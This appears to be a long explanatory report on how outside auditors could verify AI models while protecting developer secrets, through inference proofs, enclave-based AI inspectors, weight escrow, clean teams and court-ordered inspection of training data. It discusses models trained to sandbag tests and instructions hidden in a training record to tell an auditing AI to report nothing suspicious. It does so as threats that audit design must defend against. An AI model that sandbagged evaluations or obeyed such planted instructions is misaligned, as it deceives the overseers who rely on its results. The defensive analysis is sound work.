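Proving an answer takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, but this is still a large improvement. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier system to prove Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, but only when it proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 17 tokens a second for a single request.

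If the model in the invented audit took as little computing to prove as Maverick, one chip could prove all 500 answers in about 76 minutes. The auditor would receive 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and need about two and a half hours to check them, which an audit could easily accommodate. The length limit is a bigger obstacle, because FlashProve allows only 1,024 tokens for the question and answer together. A 1,000-token answer would leave 24 tokens for the question, and the output of a model that reasons at length before answering wouldn't fit.

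### What 500 valid proofs would leave open

The auditor would know that the committed weights produced those 500 answers, but not whether the questions were good. The proofs would be just as valid if all 500 questions were easy. Bicakci makes the same distinction about attestation, which can show that the right model processed the right input but not that it made a good decision.

The proofs also would not reveal whether the developer had trained the model to do badly on such tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes protecting tests against this kind of training as a very difficult open problem. Hardware might be able to verify that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very difficult.

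The developer also sees every question the auditor asks, because it has to run the model to produce the proof. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer.

Proofs are more useful for checking that customers get the model the auditor tested. Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but the auditor could collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, then ask for proofs of a random few. If the developer had to prove one answer in every 1,000, its computing costs would rise by about 7% to 9.5%. If it had secretly used another model for 1% of answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. The developer would have to keep a record of any hidden instructions it gave the model, since these also affect the answers.

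Both sides would have to trust the software instead of a chipmaker. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its reference checker accepts only valid statements. The faster checker meant for daily use agreed with the reference checker on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean version and working code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, and a bug in the proving program could leak information about the weights.

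### Proving the model as customers use it

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Companies usually run their models with rounded decimals, and small differences between the two versions can change an answer when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest developer might then be unable to prove the answer that a customer received.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking random samples of the real computation instead, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is false, the probability that *k* random checks all miss it is

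(1 − σ)^*k*

By default, Song sets σ at one half and makes 105 checks in each of three groups. The probability of missing a fraud that large is then about 1 in 4 × 10³¹ for each group. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs in private until one passed.

The default suits a customer who suspects that a company is saving money with a cheaper model, but it would be dangerous in a safety audit because a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. A developer could make a working recipe for a weapon look useless by changing a single temperature. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 691 checks per group and cost about 6.6 times as much, and one altered word would still go undetected. FlashProve's complete proof is therefore better for the chemical-weapons test, even if the developer has to run a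 whole-number version of the model just for the test.

### An AI that reads the secret for you

A proof also needs a mathematically exact statement, and many of an auditor's questions aren't that exact. For example, someone has to read and interpret the training record to judge whether the developer taught the model to hide what it knows.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a buyer who wants a forklift to show the weakness of proving only selected facts. The seller proves that the item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little fuel. The buyer pays and receives an elephant. Every statement was true, but the buyer never thought to ask how much water it drinks. Somebody who could look at the item would have known at once which questions mattered.

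Their solution is to let AI agents inspect the secret. In the dye example, the chemist and the manufacturer would each load an agent into a secure enclave. The chemist's agent would show the recipe to the manufacturer's agent, and the two would negotiate a price within the manufacturer's budget. If both accepted, the enclave would release the recipe and the payment at the same time. Otherwise it would delete everything, including the agents' memory of the recipe.

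Let ω be what the invention is worth with the buyer's investment, and α₀ω what the seller could earn from it alone. Outside the enclave, the buyer could take whatever she disclosed without paying, so she discloses nothing and earns α₀ω. Inside it, the agents split the gain from a deal equally, which gives a price of

*P* = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2

Suppose the recipe is worth $5 million to the manufacturer, and the chemist could earn $2 million by making the dye herself. Then α₀ is 0.4, θ is 0.7 and the price is $3.5 million. Each side is $1.5 million better off than without a deal. The main theorem is that if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the enclave is secure enough, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at this price. The chemist doesn't have to give away part of the recipe or post a bond, as she had to in Anton and Yao's model.

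"Secure enough" has an exact meaning in the model. The secret is split among several hardware providers, *k* of which would have to collude to steal it. If each one's tampering has a probability *p* of being detected, and the penalty is *C*, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to

Φ = *Ck*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With three colluders, a $10 million penalty and a 50% chance of detecting each, the limit is $210 million. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the limit falls to about $5 million. The lower chance may be more realistic, because someone with physical access to a machine might attack its enclave without leaving a trace. A rival might save $500 million by learning a frontier developer's methods, which is well above both limits. When an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller in the model discloses only part of it. Partial disclosure can still lead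 to a useful sale, but an auditor who receives only part of a training record can't rule out that the developer withheld the worst part.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. A budget cap limits how much the manufacturer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, so both sides usually still benefit. Nothing similar limits the harm from a wrong audit verdict, which could put a dangerous model on sale. The manufacturer also eventually gets the recipe and can find out that its agent was wrong, whereas nobody outside the developer would ever see the training record.

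Nasim Rahaman and colleagues explored a similar idea in 2024, simulating a market in which AI buyers inspected information before paying for it and forgot whatever they didn't buy. In 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed another, "Trusted Capable Model Environments", in which a capable AI model takes the place of a trusted third party. The model has fixed limits on what goes in and out, and keeps no memory afterwards. They see this as a way to handle private questions that are too complicated for cryptography.

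### A signed plan and a one-bit answer

A group that includes one of FlashProve's authors released a working prototype for audits in July 2026. It runs an AI model with public weights inside an enclave. Before either side sends any data, both sign a plan that lists every step, including the exact instructions for the model. The first steps check that the question is within the agreed scope, the next ones send it to the model, and the last ones determine what may leave the enclave.

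In one demonstration, a user uploads her own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The company learns the percentage without seeing the messages.

If an ordinary program controls the last step, it can limit the output to one bit, such as yes or no, whatever the AI does inside. At one answer a week, deliberately leaking an 800-bit sentence about a training method would take about 15 years. But a developer should also limit how many questions the auditor may ask, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one setting from a million. Even one bit can sometimes reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, confirming that a nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes.

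The prototype also lets a developer appeal if it thinks the AI has flagged something by mistake. The developer can correct an error in the data or propose a second question that would clear up the misunderstanding. The AI considers the appeal inside the enclave, so the auditor still doesn't see the data. A public log records successful and failed appeals, which would expose a developer that kept making small changes until one passed.

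The software is far from ready for real secrets. Anyone can log in to the demonstration as both parties and read each side's data, and nobody with a motive to defeat the system has tried.

### Mistakes and hidden instructions

When an AI gives a single yes-or-no answer about a long record, even a small error rate can make the answer unreliable. Suppose the training record in the invented case has 100,000 entries, and the auditor asks whether any of them taught the model to fail tests about chemical weapons. If the AI wrongly flags one innocent entry in 1,000, it will flag about 100, and practically every honest developer will get a "yes". Appeals could clear most of these false alarms. The prototype's developers argue that evidence to disprove a false alarm always exists somewhere. That seems right when the AI has misread an abbreviation, but less so when the audited developer kept poor notes.

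Appeals don't help when the AI misses something, because the developer has no reason to challenge a favourable verdict and nobody else can see the error. The auditor could estimate how often this happens by running the same plan on a mock record with incriminating entries planted in it. The planted entries should be rare, because in the experiment on secret political loyalties, a monitor that read training data made more mistakes as the share of planted examples fell.

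The developer also writes the record, so it could hide instructions in it that tell the AI to report nothing suspicious. The AI's weights are public, so the developer could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. The prototype's designers suggest choosing at random from several models when the test runs. A trick that fooled two of five models would succeed only 40% of the time. Each side could also add its own secret filter for hidden instructions.

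Bicakci studies the use of AI to assess grant applications, where the same problem arises when applicants hide commands in white text or in a file's metadata. In his design, a program hashes the original file, removes everything a human reader couldn't see, and hashes the cleaned version too. It keeps a report of anything suspicious, so an appeals board can check what it removed.

None of these defences detects an outright lie in a description. A developer could label a set of examples "chemistry revision" when they were meant to teach the model wrong answers. The AI should therefore read the examples as well as their descriptions.

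### Questions for the training record

In the invented case, the auditor and developer might agree on four questions, each with a yes-or-no answer:

| Question for the AI | What a reassuring answer would leave open |
|---|---|
| Did the training data include instructions for making chemical weapons? | Whether the model could work them out from ordinary chemistry |
| Did any training reward wrong answers or feigned ignorance about chemistry? | Whether the developer left such training out of the record |
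| Do the final weights in the record differ from those of the tested model? | Whether the record describes how the developer really produced those weights |
| Does anything else in the record need a human reader? | Whether the AI failed to recognise something important |

The last question is meant to let the AI report a danger that nobody asked about. The AI may notice one while reading the whole record, but it couldn't report it by answering only the other three questions. If it answered "yes" to the last one, the auditor would know to negotiate for a person to see the relevant entries. The AI would still have to recognise the danger, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that people will probably struggle to list every worrying ability in advance.

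The four answers would total four bits, so the developer would reveal far less than if the auditor read the record. A "no" to the second question would be useful evidence if the developer were honest, but a dishonest developer could get the same answer by deleting the incriminating entries before submitting the record.

### Proving that nothing is missing

Proving that something happened is much easier than proving that nothing else did. The prototype's developers call the first a positive commitment and the second a negative one. A hash of the training record, for example, can't rule out a second record that the model's developer never mentioned.

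A proof of training would close this gap for a single model. In 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed how a developer could commit to its data and weights, then prove that training on the data produced the weights. Any example that influenced the model would have to be in the committed data. They demonstrated this on image-recognition and recommendation models, which are far smaller than frontier models. If proving a training run cost 70 times as much as the run itself, the proof for a $500 million run would cost $35 billion.

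A less demanding approach is to check what the developer's chips were used for. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching recording devices to a data centre's network and checking random samples of the traffic against records that the developer committed to earlier. This would work best against large hidden training runs, because random samples could easily miss a small one. If the developer used 10,000 chips for 100 days, that would be a million chip-days. A secret fine-tuning run that taught the model to fail chemistry tests might take 100 chip-days. An inspector who checked 1,000 chip-days at random would have less than a 10% chance of picking any of those 100.

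The prototype's developers would therefore combine the AI with a human auditor. The auditor would first get broad access inside the company, like the METR staff who have worked at Anthropic, and learn where training happens and which records exist. The auditor would then set up recurring questions for the AI and return occasionally to check that it was still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. Each visit would still expose some know-how to a person, but the company might accept a few visits a year from one auditor more readily than a whole team reading its training record.

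## What would depositing the model with a custodian add?

If a neutral custodian held a copy of the model, auditors could test it again years later, even if the developer had since changed or deleted its own copy. But thieves would have a second place to steal the weights from. This kind of deposit, called escrow, is common in software licensing, and patent law has a similar system for microorganisms. Few people have proposed escrow for audits of AI models.

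### How software escrow works

A company that licenses software usually gets a program it can run but not the source code, the human-readable version that programmers need to repair or change it. The supplier keeps the source code as a trade secret, so if the supplier goes out of business, nobody can fix the program. To prevent this, the supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign an agreement. The supplier deposits the source code with the agent, who gives it to the customer only under agreed conditions.

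VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), which advises public bodies in Virginia, lists typical conditions for releasing the code, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or 60 days without the promised support. It gives the usual cost as $1,000 to $2,000 a year. In Iron Mountain's *IDG research*, an interview with two escrow specialists, one says that some agreements also release the code if a founder dies or the supplier starts competing with the customer. The other describes a publishing company that obtained a failed supplier's code and hired its former engineers to keep developing it.

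The agent doesn't judge whether a release condition has occurred. If the supplier disputes a customer's request, Iron Mountain generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge.

### Checking that a deposit is complete

A deposit is useful only if it works without the supplier's help, so escrow agents sell several levels of verification. The levels below follow VITA's guidance, and the last column gives a suggested equivalent for a model.

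| Level | What the agent does with software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Catalogues the files and checks that they are readable | Hash the weights |
| Inventory | Checks that the build instructions and a list of necessary tools are there | Check that the code and settings for running the model are there |
| Compile test | Builds the program from the source code | Load the weights and get the model to answer |
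| Binary comparison | Compares the result with the program the customer uses | Compare the answers with those from the product on sale |
| Full usability test | Runs the rebuilt software as the customer would | Repeat the audit and get a similar score |

The cheapest level of verification, a file list with hashes, costs $295 in EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification*. But it would show only that the files had arrived intact, so a developer could pass by depositing a trillion random numbers in place of the model.

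Many software deposits seem to fail the higher levels. Iron Mountain's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of the deposits the company analysed were incomplete, 92% needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and 38% had no build instructions. A 2009 Iron Mountain press release put the incomplete share at 66%. The company sold verification, and customers may have been more likely to pay for it when they had doubts, so the share among all deposits could be lower. The company also reports that developers often leave out critical parts by accident, and a developer with something to hide could do so on purpose.

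The auditor in the invented case could avoid much of this problem by running the original audit on the deposited copy. The auditor would then know that the copy worked and that it was the model on which the verdict was based.

### If the developer goes bankrupt

In 1985, an American appeals court held in *Lubrizol* that a bankrupt company could reject a technology licence it had granted, which meant customers could lose technology they relied on (Congressional Research Service, 1988). Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the bankruptcy code in *Public Law 100-506* (U.S. Congress, 1988). A customer can now keep its rights to the technology for the rest of the contract if it continues to pay royalties. Under the law, trade secrets count as intellectual property, and the bankruptcy trustee may not interfere with any contractual right to get a copy "from another entity". VITA's *Bankruptcy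 of supplier* confirms that this protection extends to escrow agreements that supplement a licence.

Section 365(n) protects licensees, and an auditor normally isn't one. The developer could license the auditor to test the deposited copy, but it should do so at the start because, as the law firm Finnegan points out, licensees keep only the rights they had when the bankruptcy began. Finnegan also notes that the bankrupt company no longer has to provide maintenance or training. The auditor would therefore have to run the model without the developer's engineers, which is another reason to check the deposit early.

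### Depositing what words cannot describe

Some inventions involve a microorganism that words cannot adequately describe. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets a patent applicant deposit a sample with an approved scientific institution, and one deposit counts in every member state. In February 2026, 53 institutions held this status, according to the *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

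The treaty's detailed rules, which WIPO also publishes, would be a good starting point for a model custodian. The depositor must explain how to grow the organism and declare any known dangers. The institution gives the depositor a dated receipt, promptly tests whether the organism is alive, and repeats the test at reasonable intervals. It stores the sample for at least 30 years and generally may not tell outsiders that the deposit exists. If it gives anyone else a sample, it must promptly tell the depositor who received it.

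These are the main people who can obtain a sample when somebody applies for a European patent:

| Who | When | On what undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| The depositor, or someone the depositor authorises | At any time | None under the treaty's rules |
| A patent office | When it needs the sample for a patent procedure | To use it only for that procedure |
| Any member of the public | Once the patent office publishes the application | To use it only for experiments and pass it to nobody else, normally until the patent expires |
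| An independent expert, if the applicant has chosen this restriction | In place of the public, until the office grants the patent, or for 20 years from filing if the application fails | Not to pass it to anyone else, including the person who nominated the expert |

The last row, from the European Patent Office's *Rule 32*, describes something close to an audit. A competitor that doubts an application can nominate an expert, who tests the organism and reports back without handing it over. The European Patent Office (2017) requires experts to have relevant experience and access to suitable equipment, and to do the tests themselves as far as possible.

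Until 2017, the European Patent Office required an expert receiving a deposited sample to be on an official list or have the applicant's approval. It dropped both requirements to make samples easier to obtain. Experts now sign a declaration of independence, which the office questions only if it has serious doubts (European Patent Office, 2017). A frontier developer would probably want stricter checks on anyone who might handle its weights. But a developer that could veto any expert could also block a test it didn't want.

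In the patent system, the expert restriction ends once the office grants a patent, because the patent itself protects the applicant. After that, anyone willing to give the undertaking can ask for a sample. A developer gets no such protection for depositing its model, so the restriction would have to last for as long as the weights were valuable or dangerous.

### What a frozen copy would allow

Suppose the auditor in the invented case clears the model, and two years later researchers find a better way to draw out hidden abilities. The auditor could try it on the deposited copy. This is valuable because in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that other methods had cleared. A deposit would also make it riskier for a developer to train a model to fool current tests, since auditors could later use methods invented after the training.

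Being able to re-test the model would also make it easier to stake money on a safety claim. The developer could post a bond that it would lose if a test of the deposited copy within five years found that the model could seriously help with chemical weapons. The test could show that the claim was false before any attack happened.

The copy would also help investigators after an incident. Suppose the police find a conversation in which a customer seems to have learned a crucial step from the model. An investigator could send the same messages to the deposited copy 100 times. If the step appeared in 30 of the answers, the conversation would be much more believable than if it never appeared.

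A deposit can also prove which version the auditor tested. Publishing a hash is an easier way to record this, but the hash is of little use if the developer has deleted the file and nobody can run the model.

Neither a deposit nor a hash proves that customers get the model that was deposited or hashed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, suggests a partial solution. The cloud company that hosts the model would receive a hash of the final weights and check that it matched the hosted model. The paper offers no solution for a developer that uses its own hardware and keeps the weights to itself.

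A model deposited with a custodian could serve as the trusted copy that some fingerprinting tests need. The auditor could collect answers from the product on sale, and the custodian could check them against the deposited model, although such tests can miss a closely related model.

### What to deposit besides the weights

The weights are useless without the code that tells a computer how to combine them. In the invented case, the developer would also have to deposit:

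- the tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers the model works with
- the model's standing instructions and its settings, such as temperature
- any separate safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers
- the exact versions of the supporting software, and a description of the chips
- a few hundred questions with the original model's answers, so that the custodian can check that the copy still works properly

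The standing instructions and filters would be especially important after an incident, because without them the model might answer a question that the product had refused.

The developer may be unable to deposit some parts of the system. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker belongs to another company, so the supplier may have no right to deposit the spell checker's source code. Similarly, if a model answers questions by searching the web, the developer can't deposit somebody else's search engine, and the search results will have changed by the time anyone runs the deposited model.

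To check how the developer made the model, the auditor would also need the training record. The nearest equivalent to compiling software would be to train the model again, at roughly the original cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cheaper check, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats only some segments of the training and compares each result with the record. It also suggests that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and store it elsewhere, which would make it harder for a developer to invent a record afterwards. The proposal is meant for treaties between countries, however.

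### Existing services and proposals

Companies already sell escrow for AI systems, but mainly to keep a customer's system working if its supplier fails. Under Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, the deposit is updated every day with the supplier's models and prompts, and Codekeeper checks once a month that the agreed parts are there. It releases the deposit if the supplier becomes insolvent, ends support or seriously breaches the contract. None of these conditions would help an auditor who wanted to re-test the model of a healthy company.

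*Safety cases we can check together*, a short post by someone who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, makes the most direct proposal for audits. Developers would publish a hash of each model they release, record its safety tests inside a secure enclave, and put an identical copy of the model in escrow. The custodian would publish the copy once a condition fixed in advance was met, such as public models being at least as capable in every area of risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the copy against the hash and repeat the tests.

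With this schedule, the public would wait longest to check the most dangerous models. By the time the copy was released, the verdict might matter little to customers, but checking it would show how reliable the auditor had been. People could then judge that auditor's later verdicts by its own record instead of the average for all auditors.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't check that it does. *Proof of retention* proposes that, instead of depositing models with a custodian, developers regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold a file with a particular fingerprint. The post calls this "strictly safer than escrow" because nobody makes another copy.

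Such a proof would protect the weights better, but it would give the auditor less. As the post acknowledges, a developer could preserve a file of zeros, so an auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. The developer would still decide whether anyone could run it, so after an incident it could prove every month that it held the evidence while refusing every request to examine it.

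### A second copy to steal

Suppose the developer and the custodian each have a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year. Keeping usable copies in both places would raise the annual chance of the weights being stolen from 2% to almost 4%, or more if holding several developers' models attracted more thieves to the custodian.

Encrypting the model would remove most of the extra risk if the custodian didn't hold the whole key. VITA's guidance requires the escrow agent to hold the keys to any encrypted deposit, which is convenient for a customer but would let a thief find the file and the key in one place. The developer, the auditor and the custodian could each hold one of three shares of the key, with any two enough to decrypt the model. A thief would then have to rob the custodian and one of the others, and the developer couldn't block a test by destroying its share. However, the auditor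 and custodian could open the deposit together without the developer, so the developer would have to trust them not to.

The weights would be more exposed once the custodian decrypted them for a test. An open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, attaches release conditions to encrypted weights so that only approved software on approved hardware can use them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents it as a way for businesses to run a supplier's secret model on their own machines, and a custodian has much the same need. The standard is still very new, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

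### New versions and old chips

Developers change their models often, so a single deposit soon stops matching the product. If the developer in the invented case released an update every two weeks, it would make 26 deposits a year. *Proof of retention* estimates that ordinary cloud storage for a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year. At $300 each, storing 26 copies would cost $7,800 a year, though secure storage would cost more. Checking that each copy worked would cost far more than storing it, so the custodian could reserve full verification for the versions that auditors had tested and check the rest with hashes and a quick test.

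Running an old model may also become difficult. A custodian could rent the chips it needed, but it would then have to send the weights to a cloud company, which the developer would also have to trust. After ten years, suitable chips and software might be hard to find. The custodian would need to test its deposits regularly, as the Budapest institutions do, and adapt the code before the old machines disappeared. The new machines could change the model's answers slightly, so an investigator should compare scores over many questions and not expect identical text.

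### Who decides when to open the deposit

Escrow customers care about the escrow agent's independence, but in Virginia the supplier hires the agent and usually provides the agreement. A model custodian that depended on developers for its fees might be slow to release a copy that could embarrass one of them. A levy on all developers, paid in advance, would weaken the incentive to delay, and the custodian could still pay its bills if one developer went bankrupt.

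The release conditions also have to be easy to verify. If the agreement allowed re-testing only after "a serious incident", the developer could dispute whether one had occurred, and a custodian that followed Iron Mountain's practice would wait for a judge to decide. The agreement should instead let an approved auditor run a limited number of tests each year without giving a reason. A request then wouldn't imply an accusation, and the developer couldn't delay the test by arguing about the facts.

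A custodian can also be sold. NCC Group, a British security company, bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, so customers who had chosen Iron Mountain found their deposits with NCC. Under the Budapest rules, if an institution stops doing its job, the state that vouched for it must try to move the samples to another approved institution and make sure the depositors know. Model developers would need a similar guarantee, with a right to object if the new custodian belonged to a competitor.

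## What can auditors take from clean rooms and source-code inspection?

Auditors can borrow two ideas from these practices. One is to separate the people who read a secret from the people who use their findings. The other is to let experts read the secret only on an isolated computer, under rules that a judge enforces. Both reduce how much secret information people can take with them. But when newspapers inspected OpenAI's training data this way, computer faults and a long dispute over who should do the searching delayed them. Courts also ban some experts from certain later work, and such a ban would harm an AI researcher's career far more than a patent lawyer's.

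### Building a product without copying it

In clean-room development, one team studies a rival's product and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the product's code, builds its own version from the specification alone. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so the second team can lawfully build a program that behaves the same way.

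The best-known example is the BIOS of the IBM PC, the program that starts the computer and connects other software to its hardware. IBM had published the code but held the copyright. In the early 1980s, engineers at Phoenix Technologies read the code and described what it did, and a programmer who had never seen it wrote a new version from their description. Phoenix sold the new version to other manufacturers, which could then make computers that ran the same software as IBM's.

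A clean room can also provide evidence in court. In *NEC v. Intel*, Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. NEC's own programmer had studied Intel's microcode, so during the lawsuit NEC hired an outsider who had not seen it to write another version from a specification. Parts of the outsider's version resembled Intel's too. In 1989, the judge accepted this as strong evidence that the hardware left programmers little choice, and ruled that NEC had not infringed.

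An auditor would have to adapt this method, because it protects the team that builds the new product, not the owner of the old one. IBM lost much of its advantage even though Phoenix copied none of its code. If an auditor's specification described how a developer trained its model, it would reveal the developer's know-how even if it quoted nothing from the training record. The specification would therefore have to report findings without describing the developer's training methods.

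### Clean teams in mergers

Companies planning a merger use a clean team to protect confidential information. The buyer needs the other company's prices and costs to decide what that company is worth, but the deal may collapse, and until it closes the two remain competitors and competition law forbids them to coordinate prices. They therefore appoint a team of outside consultants and lawyers, sometimes with a few employees who have no role in sales or pricing. The team reads the detailed figures and gives executives only aggregates, such as total expected savings.

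An American appeals court considered an exchange of this kind in *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, accused two health insurers of using their merger talks to conspire against it on price. The court found too little evidence of a conspiracy, partly because the insurers had shared mainly averages and general descriptions, under the supervision of outside lawyers.

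Aggregates can still reveal a secret if a clean team reports them more than once. Suppose the team reports that a dye manufacturer's ten customers pay $50 a barrel on average. A month later one customer has left, and the average for the other nine is $48. If nobody's price has changed and each customer buys the same amount, the one who left was paying 10 × $50 − 9 × $48, or $68. An auditor that published new totals after every update to a model could reveal details of the update in the same way.

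### Reading source code under a court order

In lawsuits over patents and trade secrets, one company often has to show its source code to the other side's experts. The judge controls this with a protective order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model that the two sides can adapt, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Lawyers have since adapted such rules to AI training data, as in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which covers data that Microsoft held.

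| | Model order for source code | Order for Microsoft's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Experts who have never worked for either side or a competitor, and do not expect to | People with clearance for the most secret material, whom the inspecting side names five business days ahead |
| The room | An isolated computer in a secure room; the owner may watch, but only to prevent copying | Much the same, but the owner must watch from outside and provide an unmonitored room nearby |
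| Printing | Limited portions for court papers, with no fixed number of pages | Reasonable and limited portions; Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object |
| Notes | No rule for source code | Notes may include counts and file names, but no copied data and no encrypted text |
| Log | The inspecting side records who has seen the code | Everyone shows photo identification and signs in and out |
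| Later work | Optional ban on related patent applications until two years after the case ends | No rule of its own |

The model order also lets the code's owner object to an expert. The side that wants to use the expert must disclose who has paid for the expert's work in the past five years, and in which cases the expert has testified. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. An auditor who works by agreement has no such protection, because a developer can reject an inspector without giving a reason.

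Small restrictions can seriously weaken an inspection. In *Source Code Protective Orders, from the perspective of a source-code examiner*, Schulman (2019) warns that lawyers often agree to limits on access without thinking them through. For instance, a ban on copying data into notes protects the owner but makes it harder for a second expert to check the first one's reading.

### What a lawyer cannot forget

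The ban on later patent work deals with secrets that people remember. In 2009, Island sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on deposit sweeps, which move customers' cash between accounts. Island had 19 related patent applications pending, and its lead trial lawyer, Charles Macedo, also worked on patent applications. A lawyer in both roles could read the bank's secret plans for the lawsuit and reword a pending application to cover them. The trial court temporarily barred Island's other lawyers from working on patent applications but exempted Macedo.

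The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider. Linn (2010), in *In re Deutsche Bank*, accepted that even careful lawyers may fail to keep a secret out of their later work. He quoted an earlier court on how hard it is for the human mind "to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". A lawyer who honestly promises not to use a secret may therefore still use it without noticing.

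Linn nevertheless refused to assume that every patent lawyer poses a serious risk. The risk depends on whether the lawyer takes part in competitive decision-making, which means advising a client on choices such as price or product design in light of similar information about a competitor. A lawyer who files routine paperwork poses little risk, while one who decides what an application should cover poses much more. The risk also depends on the type of secret, since details of unreleased technology might help someone write a patent application, while financial data rarely would.

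Linn set a test for each side. Whoever wants a ban must show that the information that triggers it, the activities it forbids, its length and its subject matter reasonably reflect the risk. Whoever wants an exemption must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions. They must also show that restricting their choice of lawyer would harm them more than an accidental use of the secret would harm the other side. Linn admitted that this is difficult to judge, because the qualities that make a lawyer valuable to a client often create the risk.

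### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Training data is harder to inspect than source code because there is so much of it. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) compares the 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. It also describes a lawsuit in which authors searched one of OpenAI's datasets for one copyrighted work, but cancelled the search because it was going to take more than six hours.

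In that lawsuit, OpenAI introduced one of the first protocols for inspecting training data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that inspectors had to visit OpenAI's San Francisco office, sign a nondisclosure agreement and use a secured computer with no internet connection. The authors suing OpenAI later wanted more than this allowed. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), OpenAI defended a 20,000-word compromise for one dataset, but the judge ordered it to produce the whole dataset under an updated security protocol.

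The New York Times and other news publishers began a similar inspection in October 2024 to find out which of their articles OpenAI had used for training. In a joint letter on 1 November, the publishers and OpenAI gave the judge conflicting accounts of the first weeks. The publishers had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and wrote that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI replied that the publishers' experts had overloaded the system with badly formed searches and requested hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that did not exist.

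Two weeks later, the publishers lost some of their work. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes their lawyers' statement that OpenAI engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of two machines. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes the erasure as accidental and reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, saying that the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to rerun its searches.

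The two sides also disagree about whether the publishers needed to search the training data themselves. OpenAI told the judge in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege in a motion for sanctions that OpenAI had already searched for their content, and that they confirmed this only when an OpenAI witness testified again in April 2026. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the allegations and defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. The public version of the motion leaves out much of the key testimony, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

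The motion also describes how redaction can ruin evidence. OpenAI gave the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. The judge called the data unusable, and in January 2026 OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions.

Rao and Crudo suggest a simpler method for some searches. The owner makes an index of hashes, one for each work in the dataset, and the other side checks it for the hashes of its own works. An auditor could use such an index to check whether a known document about chemical weapons was in the training data. But the index would miss a copy that differed by a single comma, and it could not help the auditor find training examples they had never seen.

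### Two teams for the invented audit

In the invented case, the auditor could combine a clean team with a locked room. Four inspectors would read the training record, and a publishing team that never saw it would write the public report. A referee whom both sides accepted, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, would control what passed between the two teams.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the questions before anyone reads the record. One might be whether any training rewarded wrong answers about chemistry.
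2. The developer states in writing what tools it has for searching the record and which relevant searches it has already run.
3. The inspectors try out their software on a mock record. If a fault later stops the real inspection, the deadline moves by the time lost.
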